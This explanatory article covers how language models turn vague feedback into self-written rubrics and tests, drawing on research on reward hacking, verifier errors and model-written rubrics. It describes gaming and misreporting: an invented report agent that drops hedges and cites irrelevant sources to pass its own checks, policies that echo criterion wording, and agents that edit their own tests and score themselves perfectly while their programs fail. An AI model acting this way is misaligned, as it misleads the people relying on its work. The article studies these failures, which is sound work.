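# When AI models turn vague feedback into their own reward checks

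## How a complaint becomes a reward check

A self-written reward check is a test, scoring rule or list of criteria that a language model writes to score its own work or that of another model in the same system. People usually correct language models with ordinary remarks, such as that a summary is too long, a design looks wrong or an answer misses the point. Developers can't use these remarks directly to score the next thousand outputs. A person or a model first has to turn them into a check, which can be anything that gives an output a score or a pass.

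The model first translates loose feedback into a check, which then scores outputs. The scores change what the model produces, either because developers train the model on them or because the model revises its work until the score is high enough.

### Kinds of check and uses of a score

In software work, the usual check is a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. For prose, advice or design, developers more often use a rubric, a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a grader marks as met or not met. The grader is usually a judge, a language model that scores outputs with or without a rubric. Some systems use both code and judges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), code decides the criteria that have a definite answer, and a judge decides "fuzzy" ones, such as whether a response conveys the same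 meaning as a reference text in different words. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns a rubric into a single score from 0 to 1 by dividing the total weight of the criteria a response meets by the total weight of all the criteria.

One way to train on these scores is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a number as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Preference optimization instead uses pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a common variant, direct preference optimization, which needs no separate model to predict rewards.

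Revision within one session doesn't change the model itself. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, documentation for a feature of its agent platform, describes a typical loop. A developer supplies a rubric, a separate grader checks the agent's work against it, and the agent revises the work using the list of failed criteria. The loop ends when the work passes or reaches the limit on rounds, which is three by default and can be set as high as twenty. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a similar loop.

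In training and revision alike, the number that the system raises is a proxy reward. It stands in for what the person wants.

### The padded summary

The following example is invented. A manager reads the quarterly summaries of a report-writing agent and tells it: "These summaries feel padded and I don't trust them." The agent turns the complaint into three checks. A summary must have fewer than 300 words, every paragraph must contain a citation, and the words "may" and "might" must not appear. The last summary was 340 words long and included this paragraph:

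> Returns rose from 4% of orders to 6% this quarter. Most of the rise is in jackets, so the new supplier's zips may be the cause. But in August the warehouse changed how it records returns, which might explain part of the increase.

After revision, the whole summary reads:

Returns rose from 4% of orders to 6% [returns log]. Faulty zips from the new supplier caused the rise [supplier contract]. Changing supplier will bring returns back to 4% [returns log].

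With equal weights, the first version scores 0 and the second scores 1. The second version drops the empty opening sentence, which the manager would welcome. But it also states a guess as the cause, leaves out the change in record-keeping, and cites a supplier contract that cannot show why customers returned jackets. Its final forecast has no basis. A manager who acts on this summary could drop a supplier because of a change in record-keeping.

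The problem is a translation error, which is a difference between what the person meant and the check as written. The manager wanted summaries they could rely on, but the checks reward including citations and avoiding two words. A grading error is a wrong verdict on whether an output meets the check as written, such as a judge passing a summary with an uncited paragraph. The example contains no grading error, since all three verdicts are correct, and a simple program could reach them. A better grader would therefore not help the manager, because it would only approve the bad summary more reliably.

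Grading errors and translation errors also take different evidence to find. Anyone who has the summary and the rubric can look for grading errors by going through the criteria one at a time. Finding a translation error requires asking the manager or checking an independent record of what the manager wanted.

Attempts to reduce grading error can increase translation error. Anthropic advises developers to replace a vague criterion such as "The data looks good" with a concrete one, such as requiring a data file to have a price column filled with numbers, because vague criteria lead to noisy verdicts. This is sound advice about grading, but a numeric price column can be full of wrong prices, a case the vague criterion at least covers. If the agent in the example had written "the reader can rely on this summary" as its check, the translation would have been close to faithful, but the grading would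 probably have been poor.

Suppose a program meant to detect hedging searches for the letters "may" and rejects a sentence beginning "In May, returns fell". This counts as translation error because the program applies its rule exactly, but the rule is a poor conversion of the criterion about hedging.

Either kind of error may do little harm while nobody optimizes against the check. If the manager used the three checks only to sort last year's summaries, the ranking might be roughly right, since summaries with more citations probably rested on better sources. That relation weakens once the agent writes in order to pass, because attaching some citation is easier than finding one that supports the claim, and deleting "may" is easier than establishing the cause. Each round of revision or training favours whatever raises the score, including changes that leave quality the same or lower it, a pattern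 known as reward hacking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a crude form of it, in which a policy repeats the words of a criterion ("I have ensured safety") without doing the work they describe. The damage thus depends on how strongly the agent is optimized against the check as well as on the size of the original error. Revision may spoil one report, while training can make the same shortcut recur in reports for people who never complained.

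### How a translation fails

A translation can go wrong in at least five ways, and one check can suffer from several of them.

- A criterion is missing. The manager's distrust may go back to a wrong figure in an earlier summary, yet none of the three checks looks at figures. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, had a model infer rubrics from reviewers' comments and then refine them over ten rounds. On a 0–10 scale, a judge scored how well the rubrics covered a reference rubric in six specialist domains. Refinement raised coverage by 1.17 points on average and by 3.80 in health, so the first translation there had missed a good deal.
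- A criterion is invented. The manager never objected to "may" and "might". In the same experiments, refinement in the cybersecurity domain added almost nothing to coverage (0.08 points) and cost 1.06 points of precision, the score for avoiding excessive or inappropriate criteria.
- A weight is wrong. Gunjal and colleagues let a model label each criterion and gave the labels fixed values, among them 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important" and 0.3 for "Optional". If the agent labelled the word limit essential, the ban on hedging important and the citations optional, a short, confident summary without a single source would score 0.85.
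- Something measurable replaces something that is hard to measure. Citations are countable and trustworthiness is not.
- A condition of context drops out. The manager may have meant summaries for the board, and not the technical notes where "might" belongs. Stephan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for no emojis in emails to a boss. They found that simply prompting a model with feedback of this kind led it to apply the feedback where it was irrelevant.

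Stephan and colleagues tried to reduce this overgeneralization in the translation step. They had GPT-4 write prompts to which the feedback applied and others that only resembled them, and they added unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. They then trained the model receiving the feedback to change its answers to the first group and keep its old answers to the rest. This reduced overgeneralization by 30%, and the model followed the feedback about as well as when the feedback was in its prompt. The method still depends on that model understanding the feedback, because it writes the "improved" answers that training favours.

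A score loses information even when every criterion is right. A padded but reliable summary and a short but unreliable one can receive the same score, so the score doesn't show which complaint still applies. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) makes the related objection that reward models often write out their reasons, but training keeps only the score.

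A check can also include a condition that the model doesn't learn to follow in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of frequently using metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality setting in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Although the reward applied only under that setting, the words also became more frequent without it, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI did not say whether a person or a model wrote the reward, so the case is evidence about rewards that stand in for a style, but not specifically about checks that models write themselves. It does suggest that carefully stating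 the context in a check doesn't guarantee that the model will limit the behaviour to that context.

### Why developers hand over the translation

The main reason to turn a complaint into a written check is that a grader can then apply a rubric to each attempt, so no person has to review them all. Without a written check, according to an Anthropic guide for developers, someone reads the output, spots what is wrong and prompts again, although much of that feedback could have been written down in advance. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature improves task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop, and also recommends it for subjective matters such as brand voice. In such matters, it is hardest to avoid grading a stand-in for what the person wants.

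Having a model write the criteria too saves even more effort. Gunjal and colleagues wanted rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, where human-written rubrics are scarce. They had models write them from reference answers, which produced roughly 300,000 criteria. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, has about 48,000.

Developers also value written criteria because people can read them. A doctor can look at a criterion that requires "about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first 4 hours" and dispute the dose, which nobody can do with the tens of thousands of preference labels used in older methods. But this only helps if someone reads the criteria. The manager in the example would probably have struck out the ban on "may" at once if the agent had shown it.

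### Where the method comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on those predictions rather than directly on the human choices. In 2022, Constitutional AI replaced part of the human comparison with a model's judgments based on written principles. Self-rewarding models, which train on scores they give their own outputs, followed in 2024, and rubric rewards spread in 2025. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several large production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports often give little detail.

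*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest origin of the loop. To train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, the researchers wrote 16 short principles. In the first stage, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful prompts using a randomly drawn principle, and the researchers trained a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human feedback.

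The same experiments produced an early example of a problem with such checks. When Bai and colleagues trained the assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. They called this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Among other changes, they rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. People wrote and revised the principles, and the model interpreted them. The model has a larger role in systems where it drafts the criteria from a complaint.

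### How much of the loop researchers have studied

Few studies follow real complaints through all three steps to trained behaviour. Those that train models on rubrics tend to start from something other than a complaint. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, started from reference answers. Stephan and colleagues did train a model from a sentence of feedback, but people and GPT-4 supplied the sentences for the experiment. Their method also turned the feedback into training pairs rather than a check that anyone could reuse or inspect.

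Work with real users leaves out other parts of the process. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), models searched real conversations and recorded runs of coding agents for patterns that separate success from failure. Experts then reworked the findings into 24 features, including user corrections and frustration. These features describe common failures across many users rather than translating one person's wish. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) trains coding agents on real users' feedback with no explicit check in between. It argues that a learned reward model would be only a "static, lossy proxy" for what users intend.

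Yoshida and colleagues come closest to the loop a manager would encounter, since their model turns comments into a rubric and then uses it to revise drafts. After three rounds, drafts revised with the refined rubric met an average of 4.30 more items of the reference rubric than before, compared with 3.41 more for drafts revised without any rubric. The rubric brought no gain in education. The researchers did not train the model's weights, and for this part of the study a model used the reference rubric to write both the poor drafts and the comments on them. Such comments are probably easier to turn back into criteria than "I don't trust them". The researchers used them because most real comments are in private files at schools and companies, and the few public collections rarely include a statement of what the reviewers wanted, which is needed to measure translation error.

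## Theory: what a self-written check can and cannot know

Theory can identify failures that even the most carefully written check cannot prevent, and conditions under which a flawed check does little harm. Both kinds of result depend on a precise account of reward hacking.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Researchers had long collected examples of reward hacking, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_true(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

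J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Their rule of thumb is that leaving out details is safe as long as together they matter less than any single detail that stays in. The three checks in the manager example break this rule because they leave out accuracy, which matters more than avoiding the word "may".

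The condition becomes much stricter for a policy that acts at random, as a language model does when it samples its outputs. Suppose a model can write a good, a middling or a poor summary, worth 3, 2 and 0 to the reader, and a rubric ranks them correctly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A model that writes the good summary 60% of the time and the poor one 40% of the time averages 1.2 on the rubric, while a model that always writes the middling one gets 1. But the first model's summaries are worth 1.8 to the reader on average and the second's are worth 2, so training could raise the reward by making the model worse.

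Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If a set of policies contains a continuous range of probabilities in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

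This test is demanding because one badly ranked pair is enough to fail it, even if training never comes near that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, a flawed rubric that still improves the summaries does not cause reward hacking, even though a better rubric might have improved them more.

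### A written reward as evidence

A flawed proxy is less dangerous if the system doesn't take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to encounter only grass and dirt, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered, and may drive straight through it if it follows the reward literally.

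Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations).

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then updates the prior, which is the probability given to each possible true reward before seeing the written one. The designer's test map had no lava, so any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Seeing the written reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was under the prior. The robot then chooses the route that does best under the worst plausible reward, and that route goes around the lava.

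In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the reward literally. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because lava could then be mistaken for a target. A rubric can hide problems in a similar way, since a grader that looks only at the listed criteria misses any problem outside them. The robot's caution also has a drawback, because it would avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key.

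By the same reasoning, a person's complaint about three drafts is weak evidence about problems that none of those drafts had. But in *Inverse Reward Design* the person writes the reward, so its details are evidence about that person. When a model writes the rubric, some of the details are the model's own guesses, and a system that later reads the rubric as the person's statement would mistake those guesses for evidence about the person.

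### The information limit

A short argument shows how much a self-written check can contain. Let W be the person's wish, F the feedback, C the check, and K everything else the model has to go on, including what it learned in training and any files it can read.

1. The model computes C from F and K, perhaps with some random choices. The wish can influence the check only through F and K.
2. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source.
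3. It follows that I(W; C) ≤ I(W; F, K). The check contains no more information about the wish than the feedback and the model's other knowledge contain together.

Suppose the comment "this feels padded" is equally likely to mean that the reader wants a shorter text, less repetition, less background or no opening remarks, and the model has no other evidence about which is meant. If it picks one, it will be right a quarter of the time. Writing more detailed criteria or taking a vote among ten drafted rubrics won't improve those odds. A rubric that requires all four changes will include the right one, but it will also require three that the reader may not want.

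The limit also applies to everything the model computes afterwards, including scores and revised drafts. Revising a draft ten times against the check adds no information about what the person wants if the person sees none of the revisions. The person's reaction to a draft does add information, as does a file of their earlier edits.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and a model may fall far below it. The model may miss part of a comment or fail to apply information it already has. Better prompts or longer reasoning can then improve the check without any new information. Writing a check can also put information into a form that a grader can use, which is valuable even if the model could in principle have worked out everything in it.

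### What prior knowledge can fill in

One reply to this argument is that K is large. People often understand more than the literal words, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to this. A listener who hears that "some of the apples are red" concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Language models, trained on a great deal of human text, can draw many such conclusions. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which concerns database queries in everyday language, argues that understanding an incomplete request depends on assumptions that the user and the system share. Users often don't know what the system can do, so the two may first need to align those assumptions.

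Experiments on incomplete rewards support this reply, but they also show how a wrong assumption can hurt the learner. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a written reward was missing one or two relevant features, and a learner asked preference questions to find the true reward. A learner with an informed guess about which features were missing found it faster than the baselines. If it wrongly flagged a feature that the reward already covered well, it started at a disadvantage because it discarded the reward's information about that feature. Questions aimed at the missing features also didn't show how to weigh them against the rest.

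A model that uses prior knowledge to interpret vague feedback will assume the person wants what people typically want, which may not be what this person wants. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who call a summary padded want it shorter, and the other 30 want less background at the same length. If the model has no other information and must choose one reading, it should assume the person wants a shorter summary, but it will then be wrong for the same 30 people every time. Learning more about people in general would make the 70% estimate more precise without showing which group this person belongs to.

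Such a guess is less likely to do harm if the person can see it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes a design called "default and edit", in which a system chooses anything the user didn't specify and takes silence as approval. This works when the user can see the default, as in a draft or a picture, but users can't edit a default inside a rubric they never see.

### Accepting and rejecting one's own changes

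The information limit has a counterpart in error rates. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that repeatedly rewrite both a program and the tests that judge it. After each rewrite, a gate accepts or rejects the new version. Let α be the share of sound changes that the gate wrongly rejects, and β the share of harmful changes that it wrongly accepts, which is its false-positive rate. If the gate uses only evidence that the agent can see, then

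α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the evidence that sound changes produce and the evidence that harmful changes produce. It is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of observations. It equals 0 when the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 when the evidence always tells them apart.

The proof compares the probability that the gate accepts a sound change, 1 − α, with the probability that it accepts a harmful one, β. Because acceptance depends on the evidence, these probabilities can differ by at most the TV distance. If that distance is 0.2, the error rates α and β add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them must be 0.4 or more. A gate that wrongly rejects only 10% of sound changes would then have to accept at least 70% of harmful ones. The distance may be large for some tasks, so the bound doesn't mean that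 an agent's own evidence is always poor.

Guo and colleagues had seven language models write programs that play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model edited its program and its tests. The researchers then scored the final programs in a hidden evaluation where the games behaved somewhat differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in all five games, although its program scored 0 in Seaquest, where random play scores about 68.

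These self-scores record the share of tests passed or a similar measure, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent expected to play well. The hidden changes to the games also explain some of the gap, since the agents couldn't test for conditions they couldn't see. The experiment involved no human feedback, so its results are evidence about self-written tests in general but not about turning complaints into checks.

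Stricter rules for the agents' own tests didn't solve the problem. In Breakout, the researchers separately tried allowing only edits that made the tests stricter and requiring each program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of six models ended with worse programs than with no protection.

Guo and colleagues added a sealed outside test called SEAL. It compares the new program with the current one in hidden games, reports to the agent only whether the change was accepted, and restores the old program and tests after a clear decline. All six models did better in Breakout with SEAL than without protection, and Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Hiding the scores also seemed to help. Five models did worse when the agents could see the scores and one did the same, though each average comes from only three runs, which often differed widely.

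Much of the benefit may come from being able to restore the old version. In a smaller comparison of four models with equal numbers of attempts, the average Breakout score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used only the agents' own tests and restored the old version after a rejection scored 13.9, which is about four fifths of SEAL's improvement with no outside information. The same kind of gate did much worse in the larger comparison, where the number of attempts varied, so its value remains uncertain.

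SEAL is an imperfect proxy. In one run, it accepted a change that raised its own score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It also depends on Atari games having a score that the researchers can compute in secret. There is no such score for how far a manager can rely on a summary, so an outside test would need that manager's judgment or some record of it.

Gates are limited by computation as well as by information. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else across all possible programs. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then works if the gate rejects it and fails if the gate accepts it. Time limits and a fixed number of proposals avoid this worst-case result, but the guarantee then covers only the score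 measured within those limits.

A program can therefore decline slowly without any trickery. Moser and colleagues describe one that solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The theorem doesn't apply to gates that consult a person.

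### Training against an imperfect check

Training adds a further problem because the check's mistakes affect which outputs the model produces next. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks supply the reward, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide accepted answers into correct ones and errors. If the check accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward goes up, but the share of answers that are accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%.

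Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which q grows. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so a larger share pushes the model harder towards them, other things being equal. The changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors, because the same parameters produce all of them. These changes can also make accepted errors less likely and stop q from growing. In simple simulations, the outcome depended on the starting value of q. When q started at 0.1, reward and correctness rose together. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout.

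They also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors. The same check could accept only right answers in one case and some wrong ones in another. If it gives the same rewards in both, training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. A monitor that sees only this record must therefore raise an alarm equally often in either case. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. Knowledge of the task can distinguish the two cases, such as the knowledge that a supplier contract can't explain why customers returned jackets.

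The proposed remedy is to have someone audit some of the accepted answers and label them right or wrong. A correction then makes the audited errors less likely, and is adjusted so that it doesn't slow the growth in acceptance at that moment. According to the theorem, probability moves from accepted errors to correct answers if the check stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, the audits cover all accepted errors, and the correction is stronger than the pull towards errors. These conditions are strict, but partial audits can be enough if the errors they find point the correction in the right direction.

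Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

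The researchers designed the test to produce the failure. The hint offered an easy shortcut, and they had already trained the model on examples of accepted errors. So the result shows that the mechanism works in a real language model, but not how common it is. The audits also took little effort and had no mistakes, since a program can check whether digits are correct. If only the person who complained can judge the answers, auditing a quarter of them could take more work than writing a better rubric by hand.

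### The case for self-reward

Some theory is more favourable to models that score themselves. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. Their reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(y | x) = log π(y | x),

the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to the answer. Each round trains the model to favour answers it already considers likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version.

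Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%. If the reward and the penalty have equal weight, an ideal update squares the odds of A against B, so A's probability rises to about 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

Fu and colleagues show that a single update can fail when the model's top answer starts out barely more likely than the others. Over several rounds, the influence of the starting point shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per round. This helps explain why such training can stabilise instead of collapsing. The training can also make a model more accurate where its top answer is usually right. For example, if a model solves an equation correctly 60% of the time, three rounds can raise that to 96%.

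The "error" in this guarantee is the chance that the model lacks confidence in its favourite answer. If A is wrong, the same three rounds make the model wrong 96% of the time, and the guarantee still holds. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The reward doesn't include what any person wants at any stage. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover systems in which a model grades its answers against a written rubric, because that grade is not the same as the answer's probability.

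A model can also grow more confident as its accuracy falls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a related method, R-Zero, for 15 rounds on mathematics problems. One part of the system writes questions, and another earns a reward for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agree on. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and later declined. Common warning signs, such as the variety of outputs, didn't reveal the decline.

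None of these results shows how large the gap is for an ordinary complaint. If a model's first reading matched what the person wanted 95% of the time, a self-written check would seldom need correcting, but at 50% the person would have to review almost every check. Finding the actual figure requires comparing the criteria models write with what people wanted.

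## Comparisons of model-written criteria with what people wanted

Researchers can measure translation error before anything optimizes against the check. They give a model and a group of experts the same request, have both write criteria for a good answer, and compare the two sets. Most of these studies start from a request rather than a complaint. Researchers rarely ask the person who made the request what they wanted, and instead use the experts' criteria or, in programming, a solution known to be correct as a proxy.

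### Rubrics for ordinary requests

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The requests cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. For each request, two expert annotators independently wrote a rubric without seeing the answers, so they couldn't fit the criteria to the better one. A senior reviewer then merged the two drafts, keeping only the criteria the annotators agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items.

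The researchers then asked language models to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the preferred answer.

| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Gap between human and own | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
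| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |

The gap averages about 26 points and varies little between weak and strong models. Without a rubric, two judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers selected difficult pairs. They kept complex requests, answers with faulty reasoning behind them, and pairs in which the rejected answer looks better, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long or sounds more confident. A poor rubric would probably lower accuracy less on ordinary pairs, where the better answer often looks better too. But misleading pairs are a fair test for a reward check, since training favours any output that scores well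 on the check, whether or not it is good.

A smaller test on 100 pairs suggests that the gap comes mainly from the rubrics, not from models applying them carelessly. Two people who graded with the human rubrics picked the preferred answer 92% of the time, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. Changing the rubric moved accuracy by about 30 points, compared with less than 10 for changing the grader.

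More computation didn't help much either. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics for each request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Extra rounds of refinement changed either model's accuracy by at most one point. But two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%. A model that misreads a request probably misreads it in much the same way each time, so more samples add criteria but not the missing ones.

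This differs somewhat from the information limit described earlier, because the annotators saw only the request, as the models did, and had no private knowledge of the person who wrote it. They made better use of what people generally expect, which a better model could in principle learn to do. Because the annotators lacked that private knowledge, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can discover what a particular person wants when it differs from what experts would assume.

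All seven judges did at least slightly better with their own rubrics than with none, but generated rubrics can also lower accuracy. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment on another benchmark in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics generated from a simple prompt.

### What model-written rubrics leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared criteria generated by five published rubric-writing methods with human criteria. They counted two criteria as a match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. CheckEval, which recovered the largest share of human criteria, starts from general criteria that people wrote.

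Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but this overstates how much the models invent. The annotators kept only essential conditions, while three of the five methods wrote 13 to 15 criteria per request. If a model wrote 15 criteria and five of them each matched a different human one, the other ten would count as hallucinations. When the researchers had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each criterion was, it put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest category, which covers irrelevant and invented conditions. Length doesn't fully explain the mismatch, however, because one method wrote only 4.4 criteria on average and more than half of them still matched no human criterion.

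The missing criteria are more serious. Many concern requirements that a request only implies. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB queries in all cases, which isn't feasible. The human rubric requires the answer to admit this and say which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires particular software libraries and coverage of "all cases", so it favours an answer that falsely claims to handle everything. Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic and so rewards an answer that assumes 3%.

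In both cases, the right answer does less than the request literally asks for. Requests that a model should refuse are the extreme case. On the safety pairs, judges using their own rubrics picked the preferred answer only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human rubrics. A model that lists what an answer should contain seems to assume the request should be answered. A rubric for the manager's summaries could fail in the same way if it had several criteria for explaining a rise in returns but none that allowed the agent to say the cause is unknown.

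### Rubrics from reviewers' comments

The experiments by Yoshida and colleagues are closer to the manager's situation because they start from feedback. Their data consist of documents in which a reviewer has attached comments to particular passages. The method has four steps:

1. A model reads the comments on a set of training documents and drafts a rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and where the criterion stops, and gives examples.
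2. A model receives a passage and the rubric, predicts what the reviewer wrote about the passage, and names the criteria it used.
3. A judge compares the prediction with the actual comment, gives it a score from 0 to 10 and explains any mismatch.
4. A model revises the rubric in the light of these results, for instance by adding a missing concern or splitting a criterion that is too broad.

Steps 2 to 4 run for ten rounds. The method uses a second set of documents to choose which version of the rubric to keep, and a third to compute the final scores. It tests the translation against the reviewer's own behaviour, because a rubric that misrepresents what the reviewer wants should predict the wrong comments. The agent in the manager example never ran such a test.

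Across nine tasks, predictions scored an average of 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the refined version. A model given the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric scored 3.97. Gemini 3.1 Pro did all the writing and judging in the main experiments, so it might have favoured its own style. However, two other models also made better predictions with a rubric when Gemini judged them.

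The average covers both real and synthetic comments, and the results for the two differed. Only two of the nine tasks used comments by real reviewers. In those, refined rubrics raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays. In the other seven, a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, and the gains ranged from about half a point in materials science to more than six points in cybersecurity (from 1.18 to 7.43). Synthetic comments are probably easier to turn back into criteria, while real reviewers may react to things that no short list covers. The tasks with real comments also had other disadvantages, since the proposal data contained only 12 documents and the essay scores had little room to rise.

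In the rubrics for research proposals, refinement corrected one misreading of a reviewer's comment but not another. One reviewer asked "Why 50?" and objected that a student was unlikely to find 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals for a bachelor's thesis. The first rubric used this comment as an example of a method that lacks detail. The refined version of that criterion also covers feasibility, which is what the reviewer meant. In the other case, a reviewer complained that a passage strayed from its subject, but both versions of the rubric use the comment as an example of a missing citation.

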